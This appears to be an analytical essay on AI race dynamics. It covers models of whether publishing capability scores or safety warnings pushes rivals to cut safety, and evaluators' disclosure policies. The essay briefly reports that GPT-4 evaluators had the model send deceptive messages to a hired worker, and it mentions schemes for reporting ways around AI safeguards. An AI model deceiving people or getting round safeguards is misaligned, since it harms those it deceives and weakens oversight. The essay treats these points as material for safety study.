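| No capabilities | μ/(2e) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Their own capability | x/(1 + e) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
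| All capabilities | Δ/e | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In the first race, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages two thirds of μ, or 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If all capabilities are public, the gap between the teams is more than 1 a quarter of the time, and the leader can then be completely safe. Otherwise its safety equals the gap, which is usually small. Overall, its safety averages 7/12 and the risk is 5/12. Each team's expected payoff is therefore 0.29 when capabilities are public, down from 0.33 when each team knows only its own.

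In the second race, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when they know nobody's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages only 1/3, so its safety level averages 2/9 and the risk is 7/9. When all capabilities are public, the gap between the teams' capabilities averages 1/6, the leader's safety level averages 1/3, and the risk falls to 2/3. Publishing capabilities that were private raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.25.

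If each team knows only its own capability, the danger arises when the winner is weak, which means that both teams must be weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger arises when they are closely matched, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μ², but the chance that they are closely matched shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. If e is 1 and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3% when capabilities are private and 9.7% when they are published.

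Armstrong and his co-authors called their result an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk from spreading true information. But in both races, risk rises most when teams learn their own capabilities, which takes only private testing. Armstrong and his co-authors thought researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build a powerful AI. Developers now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public knowledge of capabilities.

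The risk also depends on the number of teams. If the first race had five teams instead of two, the risk would be 60% with no knowledge, 66.7% with private knowledge and 67.2% with public knowledge, so publication would add very little to an already high risk. Adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or public, but can lower it when knowledge is private and μ is large, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

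### What changes when luck matters

In this model, a team with the slightest lead in score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their two-team version, a team that leads by d in score wins with probability

1/[1 + exp(−md)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the original one. For example, suppose two equally capable teams are fully careful and one of them halves its precautions, which gives it a lead of 0.5. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if m is 1, and to 95% if m is 6.

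Luck makes the biggest difference to teams that know they are tied. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. The gain is worth mεes/4 and the loss is ε/2, so both teams choose

s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, they are completely safe until m reaches 2. Their safety falls to 0.33 when m is 6 and 0.2 when m is 10. Without luck, tied teams would take no precautions at all.

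Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when knowledge is absent or private, unless there is no risk to begin with. They also prove that private knowledge is never safer than no knowledge. Publication can be safer or riskier than private knowledge, depending on m. In one case they plot, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, publication is safer when m is below 6 and riskier just above it. As luck becomes more important, well-informed rivals soon find that cutting corners isn't worth the danger, while a weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps cutting corners for longer.

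The threshold of 6 applies only to that case. To see when publication is riskier in a race without luck, take μ to be at least 1 + e. The original model then gives these risks:

private: (1 + e)²/(3μ²)

public: (3eμ − e²)/(3μ²)

The public risk is higher when

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e).

The paper prints this condition with (1 + e) cubed, which must be a mistake. With e at 1, the printed condition would mean that publication is riskier only if μ is above 3, but in the first race, where μ is 2, publication already raises the risk from 1/3 to 5/12.

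When μ is less than 1 + e, the private risk is instead 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + e)]. Together, the two formulas give a boundary for every level of enmity.

| Enmity (e) | Publication is riskier than private knowledge if μ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Publication is therefore worse in a race without luck if differences in capability can be considerably larger than the advantage from dropping all precautions. When enmity between developers is stronger, the possible differences don't have to be as large for publication to be worse.

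The plotted case lies almost exactly on the boundary. As luck disappears, its risk approaches about 49.5% whether knowledge is private or public. The case shows that luck can reverse the ranking, but it is a poor guide to how much harm publication does in the most decisive races.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. This seems realistic for AI, since a developer that comes second can still release a dangerous model. This assumption raises the risk regardless of what the teams know, because each team gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care.

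### What four historical races can show

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by what rivals knew and how far the laggard was behind.

| Case | Knowledge of capabilities | Gap with the leader | Risk the laggard took |
|---|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
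| South Africa's nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |

The missile race is the main example given of the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. This fits the claim that a country that wrongly believes it is behind will take more risks. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even though learning that it was well ahead should have made it relax.

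Better information about a rival may also come too late to slow a race that is already under way. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But according to a note in the paper, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The other cases are no easier to interpret. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched a satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. A rushed satellite launch can't cause a global disaster, and the authors accept that the space race was less dangerous overall than other technology races. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind when they gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, but the treaty also offered them technology, and they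 faced retaliation if they raced. South Africa had built six weapons by 1990 but was still far behind both superpowers.

The table has one case for each combination, chosen to illustrate the theory, so it can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of other differences between the cases. It shows that the mechanisms are plausible but gives little evidence of how often they operate.

The evidence on decisiveness has the same weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb project then rose to 0.4% of national income in 1944. The race had become more decisive, as the theory requires, but the United States had also entered the war, which could also explain the increase in spending.

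### How close the leading AI developers are

In these models of the race, publication is most dangerous when the leaders are close and know it. The leading AI developers seem to be close. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 were nearly as good as the best American models at release, and industry sources thought another American company could soon match Mythos.

However, published results measure the gap between developers badly. METR's error ranges, for example, are often too wide to show which of two similar AI models is ahead. In the theoretical model, public knowledge means that everyone knows the gap, Δ, exactly, so the leader can work out how careful it can be without falling behind. Real published results show that two developers are roughly level but not the size of the gap, so publication belongs somewhere between the model's private and public cases.

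It also isn't clear how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. New AI models mostly build on earlier ones, which suggests the race is decisive. But it may have no permanent winner, and a small advantage is worth much less if developers can lose the lead with one release and regain it with the next.

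A wide gap between developers may be more dangerous than a narrow one. In a dynamic race model by Stafford and colleagues, described in the 2023 paper, a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that a gap can raise risk. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The main findings are exploratory, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies whose mistakes could harm everyone. But if falling behind does make developers reckless, a public ranking could do harm even when the gaps are wide.

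### What rivals know without publication

Developers can learn a good deal about their rivals by paying for access to released models and testing them, so they learn little from a published score for one of these models that they couldn't find out themselves. They can learn more from results for unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that AI firms' internal capabilities are often private and can be ahead of those they have deployed.

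Developers struggle to keep their progress secret even before they publish anything. Ding (2026) writes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rival had published nothing, and the rumours were enough to start a race. A rumour may be worse than a published result if it exaggerates the rival's lead, though in this case the developers were competing for a mathematical proof and had no obvious reason to cut corners on safety.

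Developers also react to results that are already public. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and OpenAI moved resources to ChatGPT from other planned products. The published scores clearly made OpenAI hurry, but it could do so by postponing other work. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a team can speed up only by giving up safety.

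### Whether safety slows developers down

In the models, a team loses a full unit of performance for each extra unit of safety. Rinehart (2026) disputes this assumption in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, arguing that competition to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. An AI model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. Companies have less commercial reason to take precautions such as delaying a release for more tests, because customers don't notice them unless something goes wrong.

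Suppose that in the race model a unit of safety reduces performance by only half a unit. Doubling every score doesn't change who wins, so this is the same as the original race with μ twice as large. In the first race, μ rises from 2 to 4, and the risk falls from 33% to 8% with private knowledge and from 42% to 23% with public knowledge. The race is much less dangerous in both cases, but publication now nearly triples the risk, where before it raised it by about a quarter. Rinehart's argument is therefore a reason to worry less about the race, but not a reason to publish. If safety didn't reduce performance at all, every team would choose complete safety and publication would be harmless.

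In a short summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI companies regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts. They attribute this to the role of luck in research, since even moderate uncertainty about its path makes cutting corners a bad bet. Low enmity between the companies, or safety that requires little sacrifice, would explain it equally well. They also caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

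Limited funds also constrain safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks. They find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. Even a firm that knew its rivals' exact capabilities could then have no reason to stop.

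### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

The analysis so far assumes that each developer chooses its level of safety once. In practice, developers can adjust as they go, and what they see of each other affects whether they can slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

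*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that ends all profits. Once that risk outweighs the gain from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If both can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither continues past this point, because whoever stops knows that the rival will see it and stop too. If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, it keeps developing in the meantime, which lowers the rival's profits and adds to the danger. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium.

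The payoffs determine how quickly a rival must learn that a firm has stopped racing for stopping first to be worthwhile. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 30% a year through its own progress and shrink by 10% a year through its rival's. Racing brings disaster at a rate of 35% a year, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If both stop now, each firm is worth 10 times its current annual profit, compared with 4 times if they race forever. A firm that expects its rival to race until it learns of the stop should still stop first if the news takes less than five years on average to reach the rival. If firms discount at 50% a year, the news must take less than one year on average. Rivals would probably notice within months if a leading developer stopped releasing models, but secret research could go undetected for much longer.

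Faster news about a rival doesn't always help. In another version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end, and slightly faster news can rule out stopping immediately. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each is tempted to let the other go first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when news is faster still.

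In the later paper, Fudenberg and Koh let firms vary their speed while safety research advances at a constant rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable. Hiding internal capabilities until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. For example, if safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that starts racing can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices.

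Ding lists Fudenberg and Koh's work and a 2026 model by Biais and colleagues as examples in which what rivals can observe affects how much risk they take. Observing rivals can also slow firms down without any agreement between them. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may rush to deploy first, but may also hold back to learn from what happens when a rival deploys.

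These dynamic models support openness more strongly than the one-off races do, but specifically openness about whether a developer has slowed down. A firm that is willing to slow down needs to know whether its rival has too, but it doesn't need to know which of them would win if both raced at full speed. An inspector could confirm that a developer had paused training without revealing which firm would win, whereas a published score for an unreleased model gives some information about both.

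## How a safety warning can prompt a rival to speed up

A developer can reveal its progress without publishing a score. If it warns that its new model can break into widely used software, rivals learn about the danger and that the developer has built a model this capable. Defenders may then fix the software, but rivals may also speed up their own development. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding cites the remark as an example of how a competitor can read a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance. Ding models when a developer would still issue such a warning, and whether doing so makes accidents less likely.

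### What the developer and its rival decide

The developer in the model tests its system and may find proof of a danger. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone that gives it a lead the rival could still close. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects produce proof of a danger. The developer is advanced in 70% of those projects, compared with 10% of the others, because more capable models are more likely to be dangerous.

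Only a developer with proof can issue a warning. It loses an amount k by doing so, for example from having outsiders check the finding and removing details that attackers could use. This amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. In return the developer gets b, the value to it of a lower accident risk plus any outside reward for reporting. If the rival speeds up in response, which Ding calls pursuit, an advanced developer loses another 3 because its lead is more valuable, and any other developer loses another 1.

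The rival sees whether there is a warning and then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Accelerating gains it 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise. It costs 3 if there is no danger and 6 if there is, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident that hurts the rival too. If the rival thinks the developer is advanced with probability m, accelerating after a warning is worth

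10m − 6.

The rival therefore accelerates only if m is at least 0.6. This break-even belief is the threshold u. In general,

u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L),

where v_H is the gain from accelerating against an advanced developer, v_L is the gain against any other, c is the ordinary cost of accelerating and h is the extra cost when there is a proven danger.

A warning increases the downside of accelerating, but it also makes the developer look more advanced, which can make accelerating worthwhile for a rival. Before any news, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the developer is advanced and expects to lose 1.4 by accelerating. If it saw a randomly chosen proof of danger, it would raise its estimate to 70% and expect to gain 1. If its estimate rose to 60% or less, no warning would lead it to accelerate.

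### Why the rival responds only some of the time

Developers choose whether to issue warnings, so warnings are not a random sample of dangers. Suppose b is 4. If the rival never accelerated, every developer with proof would issue a warning whenever it cost less than 4, which is a third of the time. Advanced developers would then issue 70% of the warnings, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced developers would issue a warning only when it cost less than 1, and others when it cost less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced developers, and the rival would lose 1.6 each time it accelerated.

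The only stable outcome lies in between, with the rival accelerating after 61% of warnings. Advanced developers then issue a warning if it costs them less than 2.18, and less advanced ones do so if it costs them less than 3.39. As a result, 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival expects the same payoff whether it accelerates or not. If a warning costs 3, an advanced developer keeps quiet about a danger that a less advanced one would report.

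Ding proves that the probability of pursuit is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Here q is the share of dangers found by advanced developers, and K_H and K_L are what advanced and other developers lose from pursuit. The formula applies when q is above u. In the example, pursuit becomes certain once b reaches b† = 6.6.

The result does not depend on companies deciding at random, which real ones don't do. Ding also considers rivals with different costs, perhaps because some have more spare computing power. Only those with low costs accelerate, so a developer that doesn't know its rival's costs faces much the same uncertainty about whether the rival will accelerate.

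### How rewards for warnings can backfire

In the example, defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. The table shows what happens as outside rewards raise b. The last column gives the percentage-point change in accident risk across all projects, from a starting level of 3.6%.

| Return to the developer (b) | Outside reward included in b | Advanced developers that report a danger | Others that report a danger | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk |
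|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.95 | 4.2 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk if developers get no outside reward for issuing them. A developer then gains from a warning only if it makes an accident less likely. Because it pays for the checks and may lose ground to its rival, it would stay silent if it expected the rival to speed up enough to cancel out the defenders' work. A developer that would suffer only a small part of the damage from an accident would issue fewer warnings, but those would still lower the risk.

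The guarantee fails if the developer has other reasons to issue a warning. Ding mentions publicity and legal protection for companies that report, and cases where a warning protects the developer's own users while pursuit endangers other people. If Altman was right that Anthropic's warning doubled as marketing, the guarantee doesn't cover the best-known warning so far. The warning didn't necessarily do harm, since it also led banks and software companies to look for flaws in their systems.

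When b is 1 or less, the model also has a second possible outcome in which every developer stays silent, so nobody benefits from warnings. Each developer stays silent because it expects its rival to take any warning as a sign that the developer giving it is advanced. Ding argues that this outcome is implausible, since developers that aren't advanced have more to gain by breaking the silence and the rival should realise this.

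A modest reward helps because developers ignore the harm an accident would do to others and so issue too few warnings. But a larger reward leads to more warnings and more pursuit after each one, so total pursuit grows with the square of the reward, b, until pursuit is certain. In the example, a reward of about 1.7 nearly doubles the reduction in risk, while a reward of 4.2 eliminates it. If the developer would lose enough in an accident, the best reward is zero.

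Officials could easily miss the damage. As b rises towards 6.6, the share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 60%, because the rival accelerates just often enough to keep it there. Officials who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would see more warnings and no fall in accuracy. If rivals have different costs, the share rises a little, but by less than it would if they didn't respond.

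### What a confidential channel adds

Ding then lets the developer choose between a public warning and a confidential report, which reaches defenders without the rival knowing. The confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. When b is 4 for a public warning, it is 3.75 for a confidential report.

An advanced developer gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival pursues. It will therefore go public only if the rival pursues after no more than one in 12 public warnings. If the rival pursued more often, every advanced developer would use the confidential channel, and the rival would have no reason to respond to public warnings. The rival therefore pursues after about 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. About a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel, and the other developers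 keep reporting in public.

Accident risk now falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024. Most of that reduction comes from the public warnings, and less than a fifth comes from the confidential reports. Each public warning now lowers the chance of an accident by 2.7 points instead of 0.6, because so few of them lead to pursuit.

The channel also removes the danger of large rewards if both kinds of report earn the same reward. The extra gain from going public stays at 0.25, so pursuit stays at 8%. When b is 7, public warnings alone raise risk by 0.077 points, but public warnings and the channel together lower it by 0.28 points.

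In another outcome of the example, nobody issues public warnings and every report is confidential. Risk then falls by 0.125 points when b is 4, about five times as much as with public warnings alone. A confidential channel alone would reduce risk more than public warnings alone unless it provided less than about 15% of the protection. Its protection could fall below that level if thousands of firms had to install a fix and the channel reached only a few dozen.

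All of this assumes that confidential reports don't leak. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress can make long-term restraint harder, but Ding's model leaves out this effect because each side decides only once.

### Why compulsory publication provokes more pursuit

Suppose a law required developers to publish every proof of danger. The rival would know that 70% of published proofs came from advanced developers. That is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would accelerate every time. When publication is voluntary, the rival accelerates only some of the time in response to the same finding, because it knows that advanced developers often stay silent.

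In the example, this law would raise accident risk by 0.2 points, more than the largest reward in the table. Defenders would hear about every danger, but each report would lower risk by 3 points through their work and raise it by 4 through the rival's pursuit. If pursuit added only 2 points, the law would lower risk by 0.2 points, even if the rival were certain to pursue. The case against compulsory publication therefore depends on whether a faster rival does more harm than defenders can prevent. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real effects.

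Requiring developers to report through the confidential channel would lower risk by 0.4 points in either case, as long as they kept running the same tests. In this model, the harm comes from the rival seeing the report, so a law can require developers to report dangers confidentially without prompting the rival to speed up.

### What the model leaves out

Ding notes that a full account of welfare would include not only accident risk but also the value of faster innovation, the cost of checking findings and the cost of any public money spent on rewards. Pursuit could bring useful products to market sooner, which might be worth a small increase in risk.

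In this model, voluntary warnings leave both the developer and its rival at least as well off as they would be if warnings were impossible. The developer can always stay silent, in which case the rival keeps to its plan. The rival can always ignore a warning and still benefit from the defenders' work. But warnings can raise the risk of an accident, which makes people outside the two companies worse off. Compulsory publication can make the developer worse off too, because it removes the option to stay silent.

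The model also leaves out the capability scores that real system cards contain, so the warning is the rival's only clue to the developer's progress. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, for example, summarized its benchmark results. A rival that already knew from such scores that the developer was advanced would gain 7 by accelerating if there were no danger and 4 if there were. It would accelerate in both cases, and the warning would only reduce its expected gain. When a developer publishes scores, they are therefore more likely than the warning to prompt a rival to accelerate. Ding's argument matters most when a developer warns about an unreleased AI model and has kept its scores private.

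### When news of progress discourages rivals

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the developer's lead were too large, news of its progress would make the rival less inclined to speed up, which would give advanced developers an extra reason to speak. Researchers have used other models of research races to study when this happens.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. When progress is public and one firm makes its first breakthrough, a rival with none reduces its effort because it is now less likely to win. But a rival that already has one works harder because the two firms are now level. In one case with difficult research, the model's equations imply that the trailing rival cuts its effort by 29%, while the level rival raises it by 36%.

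A firm that can choose whether to announce its breakthrough therefore announces it only if its rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. Kocourek finds that when research is difficult, the first firm to make a breakthrough announces it immediately, and the other then keeps its own progress secret. When research is easy, neither firm announces anything. At every level of difficulty, firms do at least as well when they can choose as when they are required to announce or are unable to, though the differences are small.

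Ding also describes two 2026 papers on how disclosure affects rivals. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that a technology is feasible and that the leader is further ahead, and find that firms disclose them when the deterrent effect is stronger. Firms in these papers disclose progress to slow a rival down, whereas developers in Ding's model disclose because defenders need to know, even though the rival may speed up.

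A rival may also learn about its own chances from someone else's success. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first stage of research is. In that model, one firm's early success always helps its opponent by showing that the problem is easier than it could have been. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) finds that the effect depends on how similar the firms' projects are. If the projects have little in common, announcing a pending patent can deter the rival, which worries about infringing it. If they are very similar, the announcement makes the rival more confident and can prompt it to invest.

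The leading AI developers are closely matched and build their models in similar ways, so most of these results suggest that news of progress would make them speed up. A developer with far less computing power might instead give up or change direction. A single warning could therefore speed up the closest rival while discouraging a distant one.

### What evidence there is from other industries

Drug companies offer a partial test of the theory that a lead deters rivals only if it is hard to close. They compete over long periods and often announce interim results. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses data on individual clinical trials and finds that successes announced by strong rivals deter investment in the same area of treatment, while those announced by weak rivals encourage it. This fits the theory, but drug companies can usually patent what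 they find, which makes their leads more secure than those of AI developers.

News of danger can also slow an industry. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million reports of harm involving medical devices that it had withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026) find in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to information about their competitors' products. In Ding's terms, the reports resemble proof of danger without much news of progress. Proof that an AI model can break into an operating system suggests that its developer is ahead, but a report that a device has injured patients doesn't suggest this about the device's maker.

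There is better evidence that competition makes firms disclose less. Kao (2025) finds that after regulators approve a competitor's drug, a firm becomes 13% less likely to report its own trial results. *Revealing or concealing?* (Dai, Duan and Ng, 2026) finds that companies facing strong competition from existing rivals tend to withhold bad news, while the threat of new competitors makes companies disclose more of it. Ding predicts that the most advanced firms disclose the least, but neither result shows this.

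### How to tell whether a warning caused pursuit

Nobody has yet shown that a safety warning caused an AI developer to speed up. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. But the programme had been running since February, and giving defenders more access is different from rushing to build a more capable model. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

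A rival's plans from before the warning would be better evidence. If the rival had booked computing power for a training run in September and moved the run to June soon after a warning, that would suggest it had sped up to catch the developer, especially if it had received no other news about the developer's progress. Investigators would need internal schedules, because they can't tell from a release date alone whether a company brought it forward. They would also need many cases, since the model predicts that rivals often won't respond.

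An oversight body could test whether advanced developers stay silent more often by keeping a confidential record of every dangerous result and comparing it with the warnings developers chose to publish. Ding also suggests studying what happens when a government switches between voluntary and compulsory reporting for reasons unrelated to technical progress. If the model is right, rivals should respond more often to the compulsory reports. But the switch could also change which tests developers run, so a comparison of published reports would mix the two effects.

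## When published results help people who intend harm

In Ding's model, the readers of a safety warning are defenders and a rival developer. But criminals, terrorists and hostile governments can read it too, and a published result may help them exploit the same weaknesses it helps a security team fix. Publication that helps attackers doesn't make everyone worse off, because the attackers gain while their potential victims lose. It usually lowers total welfare, though, because an attack usually destroys more than the attacker gains.

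### What an attacker can learn from a report

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the risks of spreading true information partly by how the information is conveyed. The table applies five of his types to AI evaluations.

| Type of hazard | Source of the risk | Example in an evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | A bare pass or fail, showing that AI can do a dangerous task |
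| Attention | Pointing out something potent, even if it is already public | Scores showing which kind of attack a model helps with most |
| Template | An example that others can copy | An account of how testers combined a model with other tools |
| Data | Specific details | Test questions and the model's answers |
| Signalling | What a publication reveals about its publisher | A missing section, suggesting that the developer found something |

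A bare pass or fail result contains no instructions, but Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed in building it. This matters less when the possibility is already obvious. For example, few attackers in late 2026 are unaware that AI can find software flaws.

Attention hazards are easier to overlook because every fact may already be public. Suppose an attacker knows of 20 published methods, only one of which works, and can't tell which. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average. A report that identifies the right method cuts this to one attempt without revealing anything new about how to carry it out. Bostrom adds that the better defenders get at finding their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

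Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. An attacker who sees that a developer has removed a section from its usual report may guess which subject is worth exploring. The warnings in Ding's model create a different kind of signalling hazard, because a rival learns from them that the developer is advanced.

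Bostrom listed ways that true information can do harm, but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. His list is therefore useful for checking a report before publication, but is not by itself a reason to withhold one.

### What evaluators publish and what they hold back

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues named four hazards of running and reporting tests for dangerous capabilities. Doing so can spread the capabilities, push competitors to rush, encourage developers to make models that only look safe, and cause harm during the tests. As an example of the last, they mention that evaluators of GPT-4 had the model send deceptive messages to a hired worker.

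They described four kinds of material that can spread capabilities. Results can encourage investment in new weapons, and other developers can train their own models on the test questions. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities may work on similar models, and a model that researchers deliberately trained to be dangerous is itself a hazard. They suggested that developers promptly tell each other about unexpected alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, with further details at deployment.

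Evaluators' current policies make most of these distinctions. Under the Canadian guidance from ISED, evaluators who withhold dangerous test questions should instead describe how they built and checked the test set, perhaps with some invented examples. Working methods for getting past a model's safeguards should go to its developer or to government institutes.

The most detailed policy covers biology and comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, dated March 2025 on the Forum's *Publications* page, sorts the contents of a report by who should see them.

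| Audience | What they should normally see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted experts, developers and officials | Full descriptions of the feared attack, detailed methods and results, and ways of making the model perform better |
| Only those responsible for fixing the problem or guarding against it | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets |

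These are defaults, and a test's result can change them. For example, evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but not if they had found a serious weakness that attackers could exploit. The Forum's policy therefore covers dangerous results, which the Canadian guidance largely leaves out. The Forum's members did not agree on everything, and many of the experts it consulted wanted evaluators to publish how they had improved a model's performance, because readers can't interpret a score without knowing how hard the testers tried.

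Evaluators can share the details of a weakness with a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Waiting a set time makes sense if the developer will soon fix or retire the model. It offers less protection when people have downloaded the model's weights, since the developer can't recall them and the weakness may still be there a year later.

Cybersecurity has a stronger tradition of openness. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company that can fix it before publishing their findings. Britain's cyber and AI security agencies have broadly welcomed schemes that invite outsiders to find and report ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

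### Why software flaws favour disclosure

AI researchers borrowed some of these habits from computer security, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) questioned whether they suit AI. The debate had begun in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to call for immediate release, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

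Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. It helps attackers mainly when they have the skill to use a finding but would not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders when they didn't already know of the danger, a good defence exists, and they can spread it quickly and cheaply.

The framework has no numbers, but an example shows how its parts combine. Suppose 10 criminal groups would discover a weakness by themselves and 40, including those 10, could exploit it if someone published it. If nobody publishes, defenders do nothing and the 10 groups can attack every target. If someone publishes, 40 groups can attack whichever targets are still exposed. Publication reduces the opportunities for attack only if

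40x < 10,

where x is the average share of targets exposed over the period that matters. Defenders therefore have to bring x below 25%. A slow fix raises x as surely as a poor one does.

Software flaws often pass this test. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often fix them within weeks, that the fix removes the problem completely, and that automatic updates can deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws themselves. The case for publishing is much stronger once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. This condition has become more important because Gallagher Re estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw about 10 hours after its disclosure, which leaves almost no time to write one.

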